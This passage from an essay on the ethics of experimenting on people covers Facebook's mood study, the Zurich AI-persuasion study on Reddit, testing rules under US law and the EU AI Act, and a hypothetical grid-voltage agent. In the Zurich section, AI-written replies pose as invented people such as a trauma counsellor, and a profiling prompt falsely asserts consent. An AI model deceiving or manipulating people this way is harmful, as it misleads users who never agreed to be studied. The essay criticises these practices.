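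In medicine, too, a learning system may need more trial and error for some groups than for others. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) raises this concern about adaptive trials. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) mentions treatment in which the best dose varies up to tenfold between patients and the wrong dose can do severe harm. An agent's harm budget should therefore limit harm to particular groups as well as total harm.

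### Facebook's feeds and Zurich's AI debaters

In January 2012, Facebook ran a week-long experiment on the news feeds of 689,003 users, hiding some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported that moods could spread through news feeds, but the effect was tiny. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand written.

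The users had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms of service. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* gives this as one of two main reasons for the outcry that followed, along with the lack of meaningful outside review. Two of the researchers had worked at Cornell University, but the paper's editor, quoted by Retraction Watch, said the data presumably already existed when they applied to Cornell's ethics committee. If so, the application came too late for the committee to protect the users.

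Inder Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, published an expression of concern about consent and the lack of an opt-out, but the journal did not retract the paper. Kramer, who worked at Facebook, wrote that the research's benefits might not have justified the anxiety it caused, according to *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment*. He added that the company's internal review had improved since 2012.

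In the more recent case, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies from November 2024 to March 2025 in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people invite arguments against their own opinions. Their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the method. For each post, language models wrote 16 candidate replies, another model chose the winner in a knockout tournament, and an account posted it after a delay. In one of three conditions, a model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments.

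Posters acknowledged a change of mind in response to 18% of the personalized replies and 17% of those written without a profile, compared with 3% of human replies. Profiling therefore made almost no difference. These figures cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts that received a reply, because the researchers discarded posts that later disappeared. The results therefore omit the people who wrote the other 583 posts, although they were exposed too.

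Some replies were written as if by invented people. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers said they had read every comment to make sure it was harmless, but they had a stake in the experiment and evidently didn't count a false identity as harm. If the model that judged the tournament favoured the most persuasive-sounding replies, one that described an invented personal experience would have had a good chance of winning.

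The researchers wrote that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. In 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, however, the university said its committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules. This advice was not binding. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the committee received the request in April 2024 as part of a project with four studies. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* adds that the researchers never sought approval for their later switch to personalized replies.

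| | Facebook | University of Zurich |
|---|---|---|
| What people saw | A feed with some emotional posts missing | AI-written arguments, some from false identities |
| What they had agreed to | The general terms of service | Community rules that banned undisclosed AI comments |
| Outside review | None that was meaningful before the experiment | An ethics committee whose advice was not binding |
| What followed | An expression of concern, and the paper stood | A formal warning, suspended accounts, legal demands and no publication |

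The bioethicist Samia Hurst says in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that she would have checked whether the study met the conditions for research without consent. Researchers may sometimes proceed without it if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method can answer the question and the knowledge is worth it. They must then tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would also have required the Reddit moderators' permission, much as a researcher asks a school before studying its pupils.

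The researchers argued that disclosing the AI would have made the study infeasible. That may be true of telling each user in advance, but it doesn't explain why they couldn't ask the moderators, who had helped with other research. OpenAI had also tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the community's discussions, without exposing any of the community's members to the AI.

Hurst admitted that she might not have foreseen an AI posing as a trauma therapist. Someone outside the research team, reading the replies as they appeared, could have stopped the experiment when the AI did this. A new method should also go back to the committee before it is used, whether a researcher or an agent invents it.

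According to 404 Media, the profiling model's instructions in the Zurich case falsely stated that users had given informed consent, and told it not to worry about ethics or privacy. A model can't check such a statement, so if an experiment depends on consent, separate software should hold the consent records and release data only for people who have agreed.

### Which laws reach these experiments?

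US rules on research with people do not cover most company experiments. The main federal rules, known as the Common Rule, apply mostly to research that the government funds or conducts. Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady note in *Institutional Review Board Approval* that only studies meeting the legal definition of human subjects research must go to an ethics committee, and to meet that definition a study must aim to produce general knowledge. An online shop that tests a button only to decide whether to keep it falls outside the rule, because the government is not funding or conducting the test and the shop is not trying to produce general knowledge. The FDA's separate rules apply to private companies only when they test medical products.

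*The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)* (Polonioli, Ghioni and colleagues, 2023) found that companies sometimes review their experiments internally but rarely put them through an ethics review. It also discusses "IRB laundering", in which academics avoid their own ethics committee (IRB) by working with a company that doesn't need one.

The European Union's AI Act goes further for some systems. Its research exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, according to the text published by Osborne Clarke (2026). For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, Article 60 requires the developer to send a testing plan to a national authority for approval. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules out approval by silence. A test may last up to six months and can be extended once, by up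 to six more.

Under the EU AI Act, people must agree freely before a real-world test, after learning its aims and possible inconveniences, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*. Amendments that took effect on 2 August 2026 extended the testing rules to AI in more kinds of regulated products, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. The Act's new *Article 60a* lets member states allow tests of AI in a further group of regulated products.

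These provisions govern tests of an AI system before its release, and barely cover tests that the system runs on people afterwards. A company that tests a hiring agent on real applicants before launch needs a plan and the applicants' consent. Once the agent is on the market, it could test ten wordings of a rejection letter without falling under Article 60. The shop's agent is probably not high-risk, so the article wouldn't apply to it at any stage.

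Other laws still apply, including those on consumer protection, discrimination and personal data. Swissinfo reported that Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling of Reddit users. The AI Act also bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. These laws prohibit certain kinds of treatment, but they don't create an ethics committee for experiments in general.

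### Should a shop ask before it moves a button?

Asking for consent to every small change would be impractical. A visitor in 20 experiments would get 20 requests and probably stop reading them. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025), a study of software that decides how to respond to abuse on a social network, gives other reasons not to ask for consent. The researchers couldn't know in advance whom the software would act on. People who knew about the study might behave differently, and those who agreed to take part might not be typical. An abusive user could also refuse.

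Another argument for experimenting without consent is that companies change their products all the time without asking. An opinion article that the Petrie-Flom Center (2015) reproduces in part calls public outrage about secret experiments "a kind of moral illusion". If a shop may give every visitor a new page untested, it seems odd to object when the shop gives the page to only half of them and checks for harm. The test exposes fewer people and is more likely to reveal a fault.

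This is a good argument for a checkout page, as long as the shop would be willing to give either version to everyone. It doesn't excuse the false identities on Reddit, which nobody could have openly introduced as a feature. It also gets weaker when an agent writes 500 versions of a page, because the shop's staff may not have decided that all of them are acceptable. The limits on what the agent may change then have to ensure that every version is acceptable, and they should rule out any that the shop would be embarrassed to explain.

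Experiments on vulnerable people need more than this. A betting site's agent might test which messages bring back customers who are trying to stop gambling. The agent would then be measuring its success by the harm it caused, and none of the usual guardrails would trigger. Experiments that try to change people's beliefs raise different problems. Switching off a feature flag doesn't undo a change of opinion, and people who don't know that someone is experimenting on them can't discount what they read. For both kinds of experiment, a company should get consent from each person and approval from an ethics committee that has the power to refuse. If telling people everything would spoil the test, the company should meet Hurst's conditions or not run the test.

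For ordinary changes, a shop could explain once that it runs experiments, publish what kinds, and let customers opt out of all of them. Polonioli and colleagues describe earlier proposals for a consent tool like the one websites use for cookies and for an independent board that takes users' complaints. The board seems more useful, since many people click through cookie notices without reading them. A shop could also test riskier changes on volunteers first. They might not be typical customers, but a serious fault would affect people who had agreed to the risk before it affected anyone else.

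Adaptive experiments should meet the same standards of consent and acceptable risk as fixed ones. *Risk Minimization from Adaptively Collected Data* (2021), a technical paper, takes this position even though it argues that adaptive experiments can be more ethical than fixed ones.

### A power line with no human subjects

Some experiments affect people who never enrolled in them. Suppose an agent manages a town's electricity network and tries to save energy by lowering the voltage at a substation from 122 volts to 118. In the US, homes should normally get between 114 and 126 volts. Voltage falls along a power line, and in this town the last house gets five volts less than the substation supplies. Residents near the substation would notice nothing, but the voltage at the last homes would drop from 117 to 113, which is too low for some equipment, even though the town's average would still be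 within the normal range.

The agent is experimenting on a substation, so an ethics committee might see no human subjects to protect. Individual consent wouldn't work, because every home on the line gets the same change and one refusal would block it for all. The EU's testing rules cover critical infrastructure, as WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) notes, but they require consent only from people who participate in a test. It is unclear whether a household participates just by using electricity from the substation.

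Someone therefore has to speak for the town. The electricity company has the expertise but gains from the savings, and a national regulator may not know who lives at the end of the line. A small local panel, appointed by the town rather than the company, would be a better choice. Its members would come from the hospital, households at the far end of the line, and people who use medical equipment at home. Independent engineers could explain the risks to the panel and watch the measurements.

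Because residents can't opt out, the panel should have more power than the communities consulted about emergency research. It should be able to refuse the experiment, set the lowest voltage any home may receive, and call for an immediate return to the old setting. It could also insist that the company install meters in the last houses and give backup batteries to people on home oxygen before the agent changes anything.
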